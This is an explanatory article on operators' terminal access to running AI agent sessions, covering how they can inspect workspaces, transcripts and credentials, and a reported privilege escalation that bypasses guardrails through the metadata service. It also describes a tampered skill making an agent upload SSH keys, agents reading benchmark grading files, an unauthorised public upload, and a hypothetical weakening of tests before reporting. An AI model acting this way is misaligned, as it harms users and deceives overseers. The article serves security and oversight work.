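# Interactive terminal access to running AI agent sessions: security and oversight

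## Agent sessions, terminals and the ways to connect to one

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that acts on its output. A coding agent asked to fix a bug opens files, edits them, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again, often many times with nobody at the keyboard. It does this on a computer, which may be the person's own laptop or a small virtual machine that a cloud provider starts for the task. Like any other machine, this computer has files, running processes, a network connection and access keys. A person can also log in to it and type commands while the agent is working, which is called interactive terminal access.

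Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, added interactive terminal access on 5 June 2026 to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, a service on which companies host agents. AWS's announcement, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime introduces interactive shells for terminal access* (2026), is aimed mainly at developers who host coding agents there, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Other companies sell products that look much the same on screen but differ considerably in what happens when someone types. The person typing is usually an operator, who runs or maintains an agent for an organisation. The user, whose task the agent performs, may be someone else.

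### One tool call, from the model to a process and back

The model only takes in text and puts out text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness, the program around the model, builds its input, carries out its tool calls and returns the results.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one such call in detail. The harness is Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine, and the user has asked for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. Codex first assembles a list of standing instructions, tool definitions, a note about which folders the agent may write to, the current directory and, at the end, the user's request. One of the tools, `shell`, has fields for a command, a working directory and a timeout. This list, converted to text, is the context, which is all the information the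 model has at that step apart from its training.

The model's reply includes a request to call `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The request is only a few lines of structured text with an identifier attached, so nothing has run yet. The harness reads the request and starts a process that runs `cat`. It labels the output with the same identifier and adds both the request and the output to the end of the list. Then it sends the whole list, which now includes the contents of the README, back to the model. The model may request more calls (Bolin allows for hundreds in a single turn), and the loop stops when it produces an ordinary message for the person instead of a tool call.

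An agent session is one continuing run of an agent, with its own environment and conversation history. The runtime is the container or virtual machine in which the session runs, together with the service that manages it. On AgentCore, the runtime gives each session a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The workspace is the set of files and directories on which the agent works. The process that ran `cat` ran in the runtime and read a file from the workspace.

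Vendors use these terms differently. Docker and E2B call the runtime a sandbox. Anthropic uses "session" in some of its engineering writing to mean the log of what happened. AWS uses "session" for the runtime and, in places, for a single open terminal.

The last part is the transcript, the harness's stored log of messages, tool calls and results. It is easy to confuse with the context because the two hold nearly the same items during a short task. They differ in long tasks because every model has a maximum input length. Once Codex's list of items passes a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter list that represents the conversation so far, which Bolin calls compaction. After compaction, the context may no longer include the text of the README.

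Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system built around that difference. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, keeps an append-only log outside the context, and the harness passes selected parts of the log to the model, sometimes after reworking them. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says the log holds every model call, tool call and result. A person reading the log can therefore know things that the model does not know at that step. A file that no tool call has opened appears in neither the log nor the context, so someone has to look in the workspace to see it.

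Where the harness runs determines what a terminal can reach. Anthropic's engineers at first put the log, the harness and the code execution environment in a single container. When a session froze, they could see only a stream of events, in which a harness bug, a lost packet and a dead container looked the same. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container. But the container often held user data too, so Anthropic says the team could not, in practice, debug these failures. The engineers later moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the container like any other tool, passing a name and an input and getting back a string. If the container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model.

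If the harness runs outside the container, an operator who opens a shell inside the container would see files and the processes that the model's code had started, but not the harness. In the other arrangement, the harness, the workspace and the operator's shell share one machine. AWS means this arrangement when it invites developers to connect to "the microVM hosting their coding agent".

### How a keystroke gets there

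A terminal was once a physical device, a keyboard and a printer or screen at the end of a wire. Shells such as bash, which read typed commands and start other programs, still expect something similar. A pseudo-terminal provides it in software. The Linux manual page *pty(7)* describes it as a pair of connected virtual devices. The shell uses one end, called the "slave", which behaves exactly like a physical terminal. Another program holds the other end, called the "master". The shell receives whatever that program writes as though someone had typed it, and the program can read whatever the shell prints. The remote-login program SSH uses pseudo-terminals, as does tmux, which many developers use to keep a terminal running after they close the window.

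The network sits between the person and the master end. AWS's *Interactive Shells (Terminals)* describes how this works in AgentCore. Suppose an operator types `ls`, which lists files, and presses Enter.

1. A client program on the operator's laptop puts the typed bytes into a binary frame and sends it over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either side can send at any time.
2. Inside the microVM, whatever program holds the master end writes the bytes to it.
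3. The kernel passes them to the shell, which reads `ls` and starts a process to run it.
4. The process prints its list to the shell's end of the pair. The program at the master end reads the list and sends it back in more frames, and the laptop draws it on the screen.

The frames carry raw terminal output, including colours and cursor movements, so full-screen programs such as text editors work. AWS limits frames to 64 KB each and 250 a second, so a client has to split a large paste across several frames.

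The laptop sends Ctrl+C as one more byte of input. When that byte arrives at the master end, the remote kernel turns it into an interrupt signal for the foreground process, the one currently attached to the terminal. Ctrl+C therefore stops the program in the microVM rather than acting on the laptop's terminal window.

The bytes sent to a terminal don't show whether a person or a program produced them. AWS relies on this to offer the same shells to coding agents, which connect from outside, install packages, run tests and read the output in a loop. When AWS describes a shell into an agent's runtime, the user may therefore be another program.

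### Four kinds of live access

The products on sale fall into four groups, based on what the screen shows, what a user can change by typing, and whether the model is notified.

| Kind of access | What the person sees | What the person can change | Does the model learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot command | The output of one command and whether it succeeded | Files, installed packages, processes | Only if someone passes the output on, or a later tool call meets the effects |
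| Second shell beside the agent | A shell prompt and whatever the commands print | The same, over many commands in a row | As for a one-shot command |
| Attachment to the agent's own terminal | The harness's screen while the agent works | What the agent does next, through the harness | Yes, for anything sent as a message |
| Attachment to the transcript | Recorded messages, tool calls and results | What the agent does next, through messages, interruptions and approvals | Yes, for messages and decisions on tool calls |

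AgentCore got one-shot commands on 17 March 2026, eleven weeks before the shells. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports shell command execution* (2026) says that until then, developers who wanted to run a command alongside their agent had to write code inside the container to distinguish agent requests from shell commands, start child processes, capture the output and handle timeouts. The new call, `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand`, does all that. The caller sends a command and a time limit from one second to one hour. The service starts a new bash process in the agent's container, streams the output as it appears, and then returns an exit code, which is zero for success and any other number for failure.

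AWS's *Execute shell commands in AgentCore Runtime sessions* gives an example of how commands share files with the agent. If the agent has just written `/workspace/fix.py`, a command can print it immediately. But each command runs in a new process, so changing directory in one does not affect the next, and callers have to chain the steps in a single line.

Judging from AWS's worked example, the caller is usually a program. An application asks the agent to read a bug ticket and write a fix. The application then runs the test suite itself as a one-shot command and, if the exit code is zero, uses further one-shot commands to commit and push the code. AWS reasons that steps with a known command do not need a model. An operator can also use the same call to check, for instance, which version of Python a misbehaving agent has. The command runs while the agent is working, so a test run can read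 a file that the agent has only partly changed.

The model apparently doesn't receive the output automatically, since AWS suggests that the application feed error output back to the agent so that it can try again.

The second kind is the interactive shell, a command-line process on a pseudo-terminal that keeps its variables and working directory between commands. AgentCore provides it through the `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommandShell` call, and an operator can open one from a laptop with `agentcore exec --it`. AWS's *Shell execution* recommends interactive shells for exploring an environment or debugging a running agent, and one-shot commands for automated pipelines. A runtime can have up to ten shells open at once, each with full access to the container's files and any credentials the customer has configured there.

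An engineer at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried it the day after release. As Classmethod's *I tried out the interactive shell feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* (2026) shows, the newcomer gets one line with a long session number and a reminder that Ctrl+D quits and Ctrl+] detaches, and below it a bare prompt:

`[agentcore-runtime-user@localhost /]$`

That shows no sign of an agent. The engineer found the deployed agent code in `/var/task/`, on a machine with two processor cores and 8 GB of memory. The engineer also noticed that one-shot commands ran as root, the unrestricted administrator account, while the interactive shell ran as an ordinary user, a difference the engineer did not find in AWS's documentation. This was one test of one template on one day, so the accounts may differ elsewhere.

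The command in that test named a runtime but no session. According to AWS's description of the call, a connection without a session ID gets a new session, so the engineer was most likely in a fresh microVM with the agent's code on the disk and no agent task in progress. That is enough to inspect the environment, but an operator who wants to know why a particular run went wrong has to find that run's session ID and include it in the command. If the operator forgot, the prompt would look the same, and only the long number above it would show the mistake.

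E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, provides a shell of this kind through `e2b sandbox connect`. A person can use it to inspect the files and processes of a running sandbox. E2B says that leaving the shell closes only the terminal and the sandbox keeps running. Docker covers the first two kinds with one command, `sbx exec`. It runs an ordinary command in the sandbox, or opens a shell when used with `-it` and `bash`. Docker also documents an option for running a command as root.

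A second shell can change the agent's files immediately, but it cannot change the settings of a process that is already running. This usually causes problems with environment variables, the named values that a program receives when it starts. To set one permanently in a local Docker sandbox, a person opens a shell and adds a line to a particular file. Docker's *Usage* warns that the new value applies only to sessions and agents that start afterwards. An agent that is already running keeps the old value until someone restarts it.

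The model has no information about the second shell because, in the loop that Bolin describes, the context contains only what the harness puts there. Suppose an operator opens a shell after the `cat` call in Bolin's README example and corrects a mistake in the file. The copy in the context still contains the mistake, and the model will keep working from that copy until a later tool call rereads the file or exposes the difference.

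AgentCore lets outside agents use its shells as working tools, which complicates watching them. Every shell has an ID, and AWS's sample code for a coding agent opens one under the ID `agent-workspace`. If an operator connects to the same session with that ID, he enters the agent's own shell, but the service disconnects the earlier client with a code meaning that another one has taken its place. An operator who only wants to look should open a shell under a different ID.

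### Joining the agent instead of standing beside it

Docker's cloud sandboxes let a person into the agent's own terminal without displacing anyone. Docker's *sbx attach* defines the command as a pseudo-terminal session "against the sandbox's agent process", so the screen shows the harness's interface, such as Claude Code's, and keystrokes go to the harness. A person can start the agent, press Ctrl+\ to detach, and reattach later. According to Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes*, reattaching joins the existing agent session. `sbx attach` exists only for cloud sandboxes; on a local machine, `sbx run` is the command for reattaching.

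Docker's dashboard has a separate key for each kind of entry. With a sandbox selected, Enter attaches to the agent session and `x` opens a shell inside the sandbox. Typing `exit` in that shell closes it and doesn't affect the agent. Quitting the full-screen program in the agent's own terminal quits the agent, so there is a separate key for detaching.

The fourth kind uses no terminal on the remote side. Anthropic's *Connect to a Managed Agents session from your terminal* describes a command, `ant beta:sessions connect`, that runs in a terminal window on the person's laptop, loads the transcript of a Managed Agents session and follows it live. It shows messages and tool calls, with each call's duration and outcome, and Ctrl+O shows the full inputs and results. There is no shell prompt, but the person can send a message, press Esc to interrupt the agent, or answer when a tool call is waiting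 for approval. The answer can be yes, no, or no with a reason, which the client sends with the refusal.

Here, Ctrl+C detaches the viewer but leaves the session running. An operator used to a shell, where Ctrl+C kills the foreground program, could press it to halt a misbehaving agent, see the display close, and conclude that the agent had stopped.

The terminal view is also limited to a session's primary thread, which includes the messages that the coordinating agent exchanges with its helpers. When an agent hands work to others, a person needs the browser version to follow every thread.

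Remote Control, a feature of Claude Code, also belongs to this kind, although the agent runs on the user's own machine. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* calls the phone or browser "just a window into that local session". The Claude Code process on the user's machine makes only outgoing connections. It registers with Anthropic's servers and polls them for work, and the servers relay messages between it and the phone. The conversation stays the same on every device, so a user can send one instruction from a laptop and the next from a phone. If the local process stops, the session ends.

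Someone who is attached to a transcript and has no shell can still affect the machine by asking the agent to list a directory or delete a file. The agent may well do so, but the model can misread or decline the request, and the harness's permission rules also apply. The user then sees the harness's report of the result, whereas someone in a second shell can delete the file directly and check that it is gone.

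### When the agent is running in the terminal

The four kinds are harder to tell apart when a coding agent and a shell take turns in the same window. For example, an operator opens an interactive shell on AgentCore and types `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. He then starts Claude Code from the same prompt and types `npm test` again. The connection, the pseudo-terminal and the text are the same as before, but the text is now a message to a model. The model will probably call its shell tool to run the tests, though it might ask for permission first, look at the configuration, or ask what he wants to find out.

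The kind of access depends on which program is reading keystrokes at the shell's end of the pseudo-terminal, since the connection itself has not changed. Bash was reading them at first, so the operator had a second shell. After the operator typed one word, the harness began reading them instead, which put the operator in the agent's own terminal.

A shortcut in Claude Code complicates the case. If a line begins with an exclamation mark, as in `! npm test`, the harness runs the command directly. According to Anthropic's guide to interactive mode, the model neither interprets nor approves the command. The harness still adds the command and its output to the context, so the model learns of a shell command that a person typed. When Claude Code's sandboxing is on, it restricts the commands that the model runs, but commands typed after the exclamation mark run outside the sandbox, except in a strict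 mode. Pasting text that begins with an exclamation mark into an empty prompt switches to shell mode automatically.

Before a release in late June 2026, the output of a command run with the shortcut went into the context, and the model did nothing until the next message. Since then, according to Anthropic's *Week 26 · June 22–26, 2026* (2026), Claude responds to the output as soon as it arrives. This helps a developer who wants test failures explained, but an operator who wants to check one thing without disturbing the agent now has to know about the `respondToBashCommands` setting to restore the old behaviour.

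Timing also depends on the kind of input. If the agent is running tool calls, a typed message waits until they finish and then reaches the model within the same turn. A command with the exclamation mark waits for the whole turn to end. If an operator sees the agent working in the wrong directory and types "stop, wrong directory", the model receives the message only after the current calls have run, whereas pressing Esc interrupts the agent.

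A developer can also switch from the agent to the shell by pressing Ctrl+Z, which suspends Claude Code and returns the terminal to bash until the command `fg` brings the agent back. While the agent is suspended, `npm test` runs as an ordinary shell command and is not sent to the model. A developer can therefore use two or three kinds of access within a minute over one connection. AWS clearly expects this, since its announcement invites developers to "interact with the agent, inspect files, run ad-hoc commands". AWS's logs would show a single connection, because the service does not record what passes through an interactive shell.

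## What an operator can learn from the workspace

An operator with a second shell can check an agent's claims by inspecting the machine. Inspection means reading the machine's current state, such as the files on disk and the running processes, rather than the agent's progress messages and final summary.

The transcript falls between the two, because it also holds each command's output as the harness received it, before the model could reword it. That output can still leave out most of what happened. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tampered skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. An added instruction leads the agent to run `sync_cache.sh` before it reports. The script uploads the account's private SSH keys to an outside server, then performs the check the user expected. The transcript shows only a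 single successful command. An operator who opens the script in a second shell can see the upload line, which the agent may never have read.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) report a more innocent gap between work and results. They gave small models a synthetic patient chart of 98 files and asked for 15 output files. One model completed only 44% of the task on average over 50 runs, probably because it often tried to write outside the permitted folder and the sandbox rejected the files. A larger model then audited the transcript and the workspace and reported what was missing. After the agent acted on the report, completion rose to 78%. The researchers didn't test an audit of the transcript alone, so it's unclear how much inspecting the workspace helped. But an operator could have noticed a missing file by listing one directory.

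Transcripts are also slow to read. The same team asked eight people questions about long agent runs. Participants took 145 seconds per question and got 80% right with an ordinary dashboard, compared with 90 seconds and 93% with the team's own interface. The study was small and the team was testing its own tool, but even 90 seconds is a long time to spend on a question such as which files a run produced.

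### What the second shell shares with the agent

A second shell shares whatever belongs to the container. It doesn't share what belongs to another process.

| | Shared with the agent? | How the operator can see the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Yes, within the same container and subject to file permissions | Open them |
| Network | Yes, unless the harness restricts the agent's commands | Read the harness's sandbox settings |
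| Process list | Usually | `ps aux` |
| Environment variables | No, each process has its own copy | Starting values only, through `/proc` |
| Working directory | No | Through `/proc` |
| The model's context | No | Indirectly, through the transcript |

Files are the simplest source of information in the workspace. Mantis, an agent platform from MIT, gives the operator a file browser, an editor and a terminal. Its *Agent workspace* describes all three as opening "the same filesystem the agent is using". The agent can rewrite a file while the operator is reading it. Mantis's editor marks the rewritten file with a blue dot, but a plain shell leaves the old text on the screen without warning.

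The operator and the agent may have different network access because a harness can restrict the commands it runs. The sample settings in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* block outbound network access for commands that Codex runs in workspace-write mode unless someone opts in. A download can therefore fail for the agent but work for the operator on the same machine.

Linux exposes some of another process's private state through `/proc`, a directory of files that the kernel generates on request. If the harness is process 812, the file `/proc/812/environ` lists the environment variables it started with. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), the file doesn't reflect changes the process makes later. The link `/proc/812/cwd` leads to the process's working directory (Linux man-pages, *proc_pid_cwd(5)*). The agent's last command may have run in a different directory, since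 Codex's shell tool lets each call set its own working directory.

The kernel checks permissions before it allows either lookup. In general, root can read the starting variables of another account's process, but an ordinary account can't. The Classmethod engineer found that one-shot commands on AgentCore ran as root and the interactive shell did not, so an operator whose lookup fails in the shell might succeed by sending the same line as a one-shot command.

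The process list also changes if the harness runs in a separate container. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, groups them into pods, and the containers in a pod can share one process list. Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod* notes that each container can then see the others' processes, including passwords passed as arguments or environment variables, and can reach their files through `/proc`. Only ordinary Unix permissions protect these passwords and files. Without that sharing, the harness doesn't appear in the operator's process list, and the operator could wrongly conclude that the agent had crashed.

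### Checking a report that all tests pass

Suppose a user has asked Codex to fix invoices that carry the wrong date when a customer orders late in the evening. The harness and the project share a container and an account. The agent edits `invoices.py` and reports that all 48 tests pass. At 14:20 an operator opens a second shell to check.

The operator first runs `git status`, which lists changed and new files, and `git diff HEAD`, which shows how tracked files differ from the last commit. The only difference is six lines in `invoices.py`, so the operator knows what the fix is and that the agent has not left weakened tests behind. Git can't show who wrote those lines, because it records an author only when somebody commits. If the agent had committed its work, `git diff HEAD` would have printed nothing, and the operator would have had to compare the branch with its starting point.

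The project writes its test results to `test.log`, where the last line is "48 passed". Any program with permission to write to the file could have put that line there, and the agent could have done so without running any tests. The modification times are more informative. The log was last modified at 14:02 and `invoices.py` at 14:05, so if the times are right, the agent changed the code after the last logged run. The agent's report may have been true of an earlier version. The operator has to look at the log before rerunning the tests, since the rerun will overwrite it.

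`ps aux` lists the harness, the operator's own shell and a preview server that started at 13:40. It shows no test process, but the agent may still have run the tests, because finished processes drop off the list. A Python program normally loads its code when it starts, so unless the preview server reloads changed files, it is still running the old `invoices.py`, and a user who opens the preview will see the wrong date even if the fix is correct.

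Then the operator runs `python -m pytest`, and one of the 48 tests fails. The test expects an invoice dated 1 April for an order placed at 23:30 UTC on 31 March 2026, but gets one dated 31 March. With the log in mind, the operator could easily conclude that the edit at 14:05 broke the fix and that the agent never checked.

But the company is in Berlin, where the order arrived at 1:30 a.m. on 1 April. The code uses the machine's local time, which a program can take from the environment variable `TZ`. Whoever set up Codex put `TZ = "Europe/Berlin"` under `shell_environment_policy` in its configuration file. As OpenAI explains, that section controls which variables Codex passes to the processes it launches. Codex did not launch the operator's shell, which has no `TZ` and falls back to UTC. When the operator runs `TZ=Europe/Berlin python -m pytest`, all 48 tests pass.

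The difference is hard to find. Typing `env` prints the operator's own variables. The agent's test process had `TZ` set, but it has ended, so its entry in `/proc` is gone. The harness is still running, but it adds `TZ` only to the commands it launches, so the variable may not appear in the harness's own starting environment. The operator has to know that the configuration file exists and read it.

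Even the corrected rerun shows only that the current files pass these tests on a machine set to Berlin time. If the live invoice service runs in UTC, as many servers do, the failed test was the useful result, because the agent's tests passed thanks to a setting that the live service lacks. The operator can't tell from the workspace alone which time zone the live service uses and has to look it up.

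Environment variables can also cause the operator to run tests that the agent skipped. Codex has an automatic filter that withholds variables from the agent's commands if their names contain words such as KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. Suppose the project had another test, which contacts the payment provider and is skipped when `PAYMENT_KEY` is missing. With the filter on, the agent's run would skip this test. If the operator reran the tests to check the agent's report, in a shell where the key is set, the test would contact the provider with a real key.

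### What leaves no trace in the workspace

Daytona, which provides sandboxes for agents, recommends many of these checks to users of its web terminal. Its promise of "Complete Visibility and Control" is too strong, because the terminal shows only one machine at one moment.

In the invoice example, the test files match the last commit at 14:20. The agent could have weakened a test at 13:55, run the suite, and restored the file before it reported. Git would show no difference, and only the test file's modification time might hint at the change. Some harnesses keep more records, such as Claude Code, which stores snapshots of files. It also gives the model a scratchpad directory for helper scripts and drafts, which lasts as long as the session's transcript. According to Anthropic, the scratchpad exists only when the user signs in with a claude.ai account and the session uses Anthropic's own API,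 so an operator whose agents reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock would not find one.

Reading a file doesn't show up in a Git diff either. Bühler and colleagues ran Codex with three models on 77 benchmark tasks, three times each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed every test, the agent had read the benchmark's grading files in 7% of cases and had done things unrelated to the task in 18%. The researchers could count these cases because they had kept system-level traces, but an operator who looked at the workspace afterwards would have found a correct answer and had little reason to suspect anything.

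Actions on other machines are even harder to detect from the workspace. *AgentSpy* recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent had already retrieved the correct data to its own machine. It then uploaded the data to a public paste site, without authorisation, because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. An operator inspecting the workspace would have found the correct data there, but would have learned of the public copy only if the agent had left a trace of it in a script or log.

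The same limit applies to ordinary work. A Git workspace records the remote branch's position as of the last contact with the server, so an operator has to query the server to learn what is on it now.

An operator also can't tell from the workspace why the model chose an action. One task in the study asks the agent to find made-up references in a bibliography. In one run, the agent searched Crossref, a database of scholarly publications, and got only loose matches for three suspicious entries. Its web searches found nothing, and a script for Google Scholar failed because a software package was missing. The agent named the three entries anyway, because their identifiers looked odd and it had found no close match. It was right and passed all nine tests.

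The answer file would have been identical if every search had worked, so in this case the transcript, which contains the failed searches, is better evidence than the workspace. The transcript may not contain the model's reasoning, because some providers return it only in encrypted form. *Session management*, from the documentation for Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, lists reasoning summaries among the saved items, but only "when available". Such a summary is still part of the agent's account, and the operator can't confirm it by looking at the files.

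### What else the operator can read

The operator who was looking for `TZ` ended up in `~/.codex`, where Codex keeps its settings and transcripts. The directory can also hold Codex's login credentials, in a file called `auth.json`. Other coding agents on the same machine would have stored their transcripts in a similar place.

| Coding agent | Where transcripts are | How long they stay by default |
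|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `~/.claude/projects/` | 30 days, with exceptions |
| Codex | `~/.codex/sessions/` | No age limit in OpenAI's configuration guide |
| Gemini CLI | `~/.gemini/tmp/<project_hash>/chats/` | 30 days |

These periods matter mainly on long-lived machines, since a temporary microVM may disappear long before 30 days have passed. Claude Code's rule also has exceptions. Anthropic says Claude Code normally keeps transcripts of any age from sessions started or most recently continued in its desktop apps, and pauses the deletion of old files if it can't safely determine the retention period.

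OpenAI's Codex has a setting that turns off local history and another that caps the size of `history.jsonl`. The cap probably doesn't limit the full conversations, because *Codex (OpenAI) Session Files Structure* (lin-guanguo, 2025) describes `history.jsonl` as an index and places the conversations in dated folders under `sessions/`. *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) likewise reports one file per session there, with every prompt, response, tool call and approval decision. There may also be copies outside the machine, since chats from users signed in to ChatGPT stay in their accounts until they delete them, according to OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*.

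A workspace can accumulate a lot of text. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported having 379 MB of Claude Code transcripts on his own machine. An operator who searches such a folder for one error message will also see the surrounding text, which may come from other projects and other weeks.

Transcripts also collect secrets from elsewhere. Claude Code writes them to disk as plain text, and they include everything that passes through a tool, such as file contents, command output and pasted text. If the agent reads a `.env` file, where projects often keep passwords and keys, the values are copied into the transcript, and deleting the file doesn't remove them from it. Anthropic states that file permissions are the only protection for these transcripts, so an operator who logs in under the agent's account, or as root, can read them all.

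Codex also keeps summaries of earlier work under `~/.codex/memories/`. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex redacts secrets from the memory fields it generates. An operator could still learn from these summaries what a user had worked on before the current task.

Other secrets are outside the transcripts. Codex can read an API key or an access token from an environment variable, as OpenAI's *Environment variables* describes. AWS suggests checking an agent's environment with a command that begins with `env | grep AWS`, which prints every variable with AWS in its name or value. On some machines, those include access keys. The second half of the command queries the metadata service, from which programs can obtain the agent's cloud credentials. An operator who only wants to check a region setting can display working keys by accident.

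The least obvious store of secrets is a heap snapshot, a copy of a program's memory that developers use to diagnose high memory use. Claude Code's `/heapdump` command writes one containing the full conversation and any credentials the process held. Neither the automatic clean-up nor the command for clearing a project's data deletes it.

Users' own documents are easier to come across. When a user attaches a file to a chat, Mantis stores it in `/home/user/uploads`, in the same container that the operator's terminal opens. In the invoice example, the user might have attached a real customer's invoice to show the wrong date. The operator would find it by listing the directory, even if the user had expected only the agent to open it, and the arguments over privacy start from cases like this.

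A harness that runs outside the container, as in Anthropic's Managed Agents, can keep its transcripts and settings where the operator can't reach them. The uploaded invoice would still be in the container if the agent needed it for the task, but the operator would no longer find the `TZ` setting that explained the failed test.

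## Whose permissions the shell uses

An operator who finds a customer's invoice in the workspace can read it if his Linux account has permission to open the file. He also needs cloud permissions to fetch other customers' invoices from the company's cloud storage. He can get these through a shell inside the agent's runtime, because commands typed there can use the agent's cloud identity.

AWS sets permissions through Identity and Access Management (IAM) for people's accounts and for roles, which are identities that a person or program takes on temporarily. Every AgentCore runtime has an execution role and uses that role's permissions. An agent that answers questions about invoices might have a role that can read the invoice files and call a model.

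Someone who works with this agent could hold any of three permissions:

- to send the agent a request, which on AgentCore takes the IAM permission `InvokeAgentRuntime`
- to run a command in the agent's runtime, which takes `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` for one-shot commands and `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommandShell` for interactive shells
- to do what the execution role allows, such as reading every invoice in storage

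AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* advises that not everyone who can invoke an agent should be able to run commands. An employee who can only send requests can ask the agent for every invoice, but it can refuse. If she can also run commands, she may get the permissions of the agent's role, even though no IAM rule grants them to her.

### How a command gets the role's credentials

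An agent's code has to prove to AWS that it is acting under the execution role. AgentCore supplies temporary credentials for this, so the developer doesn't have to store a permanent key in the container, where anyone who copied the container would get the key too. A program requests the credentials from the metadata service at an address inside the virtual machine, receives two keys and a token, and uses them to sign its calls to AWS. AWS's software libraries do this automatically, so a developer may never notice it.

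The Classmethod engineer who tried the interactive shell found no AWS credentials in the environment variables, but the metadata service returned a set valid for about 55 minutes.

The metadata service doesn't distinguish the agent from other programs on the machine. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials", and that includes a person at a shell prompt.

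An operator doesn't have to look for the role's credentials. If the container includes AWS's command-line tool, the tool will normally find them automatically when the operator uses it to download a file from cloud storage. AWS's guide to one-shot commands lists this kind of download as a common use. An operator could therefore use the agent's permissions without realising it. An operator could also copy the credentials and use them from another computer until they expire, unless a network rule prevents it.

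### The argument, premise by premise

Privilege escalation means that someone with limited permissions obtains wider ones. The argument that command access allows it has four premises:

1. Some people who can run commands in a runtime have fewer cloud permissions than its execution role.
2. A command in the runtime can obtain the role's credentials.
3. AWS services judge a request by the credentials that sign it, whoever typed the command.
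4. No other control outside the runtime blocks the request.

If all four hold, those people can do whatever the role can do. AWS acknowledges in its documentation that commands can obtain the credentials, and IAM judges requests by their credentials, so the argument depends mostly on how a company has set up its accounts. If only cloud administrators can open shells, and they can already read every invoice, they gain nothing from the agent's role. A storage service that accepts requests only from certain networks might also stop someone from using copied credentials elsewhere, though it would still accept requests sent from inside the runtime.

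### BeyondTrust's test

BeyondTrust, which sells access-management products, tried this on AgentCore. Its *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* includes a log of one such call, from 26 May 2026. The caller had an AWS identity with permission to run one-shot commands and knew the runtime's identifier, which anyone with suitable read access could look up.

A single call was enough to obtain the execution role's credentials. AgentCore ran the call's command as root inside the microVM, alongside the agent's own process, which runs under an ordinary account. The command requested the credentials from the metadata service, and AgentCore returned them to the caller as normal output. BeyondTrust then used them to query AWS, which confirmed that they belonged to the runtime's execution role.

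The request never reached the model or its guardrails, the filters that check a model's input and output. A guardrail might stop an agent from revealing bank details, but it doesn't check a command sent straight to bash. AWS gives a similar warning about AgentCore Gateway, a service that can apply guardrails and access rules to calls before they reach a runtime. A caller who can reach the runtime directly bypasses all of them, so AWS recommends configuring the runtime to accept calls only from the gateway.

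"Bypassing guardrails" here refers only to the controls between the caller and the model. The storage service still blocks anything the role isn't allowed to do.

BeyondTrust got the same result from AgentCore's managed harness, which AWS builds on top of the runtime. BeyondTrust says one permission is enough there too, but the table in AWS's *Security and access controls* lists both the command permission and `InvokeAgentRuntime` for one-shot commands on a harness. The difference probably matters little for an employee who already uses the agent, since she needs `InvokeAgentRuntime` to send it requests.

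Another variant lets the attacker choose the role. Someone who can create a new runtime, attach an existing role to it and run commands there can pick a more powerful role than any existing agent has. This takes more permissions, including `iam:PassRole`, which controls who may hand a role to a service. A company that restricts access to its existing agents could therefore still be exposed to this attack from people who can deploy new ones.

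The demonstration apparently used a new session ID, so it probably started a fresh microVM and didn't enter anyone's running task. It shows that a caller can take the role's credentials, but it doesn't show the caller reading another user's files. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in customers worrying about permissions, but this hardly weakens its central finding, which closely matches AWS's documentation.

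### Do the results apply to interactive shells?

BeyondTrust tested only one-shot commands, and its sample log predates the release of interactive shells. The main reason to think its result also applies to interactive shells is AWS's statement that the two command interfaces "share the same security model". The Classmethod test supports this, since the engineer apparently read the role's credentials from an interactive shell that wasn't running as root. Reading the credentials therefore doesn't seem to require root access, and forcing operators to use a non-root account wouldn't protect the role.

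But the separate permissions matter when a company tries to block access. BeyondTrust recommends a rule that denies `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` to every role in an organisation except those on an approved list. Its sample rule doesn't list `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommandShell`. A company that copied the rule as written would block one-shot commands but could leave interactive shells open to anyone with a broad AgentCore permission.

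It is less clear how callers must authenticate. A runtime can accept either calls signed with AWS credentials or bearer tokens, which a login service issues and the caller presents as proof of identity. BeyondTrust reports that runtimes set up for tokens reject the one-shot call. This setup may not block interactive shells, though, because AWS's guide to them includes an example that opens one with a bearer token. AWS's security page says that shell callers sign with AWS credentials and doesn't mention tokens.

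BeyondTrust's call most likely failed because it had the wrong kind of credential. AWS says a runtime supports one authentication method at a time, so a runtime set up to accept tokens would refuse a call signed with AWS credentials, whatever the caller wanted to do. BeyondTrust doesn't describe trying the call with a valid token, so its result doesn't show that someone with a token couldn't open a shell.

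A company that switches to tokens to keep people out of its runtimes should test whether the token an employee normally gets for talking to the agent also opens a shell. If it does, the company has merged two permissions that AWS tells it to keep separate. A runtime can require particular scopes or claims in a token, which are statements about what its holder may do, but it's unclear whether it can require one scope for requests and another for shells.

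### AWS's answer, and the comparison with ordinary servers

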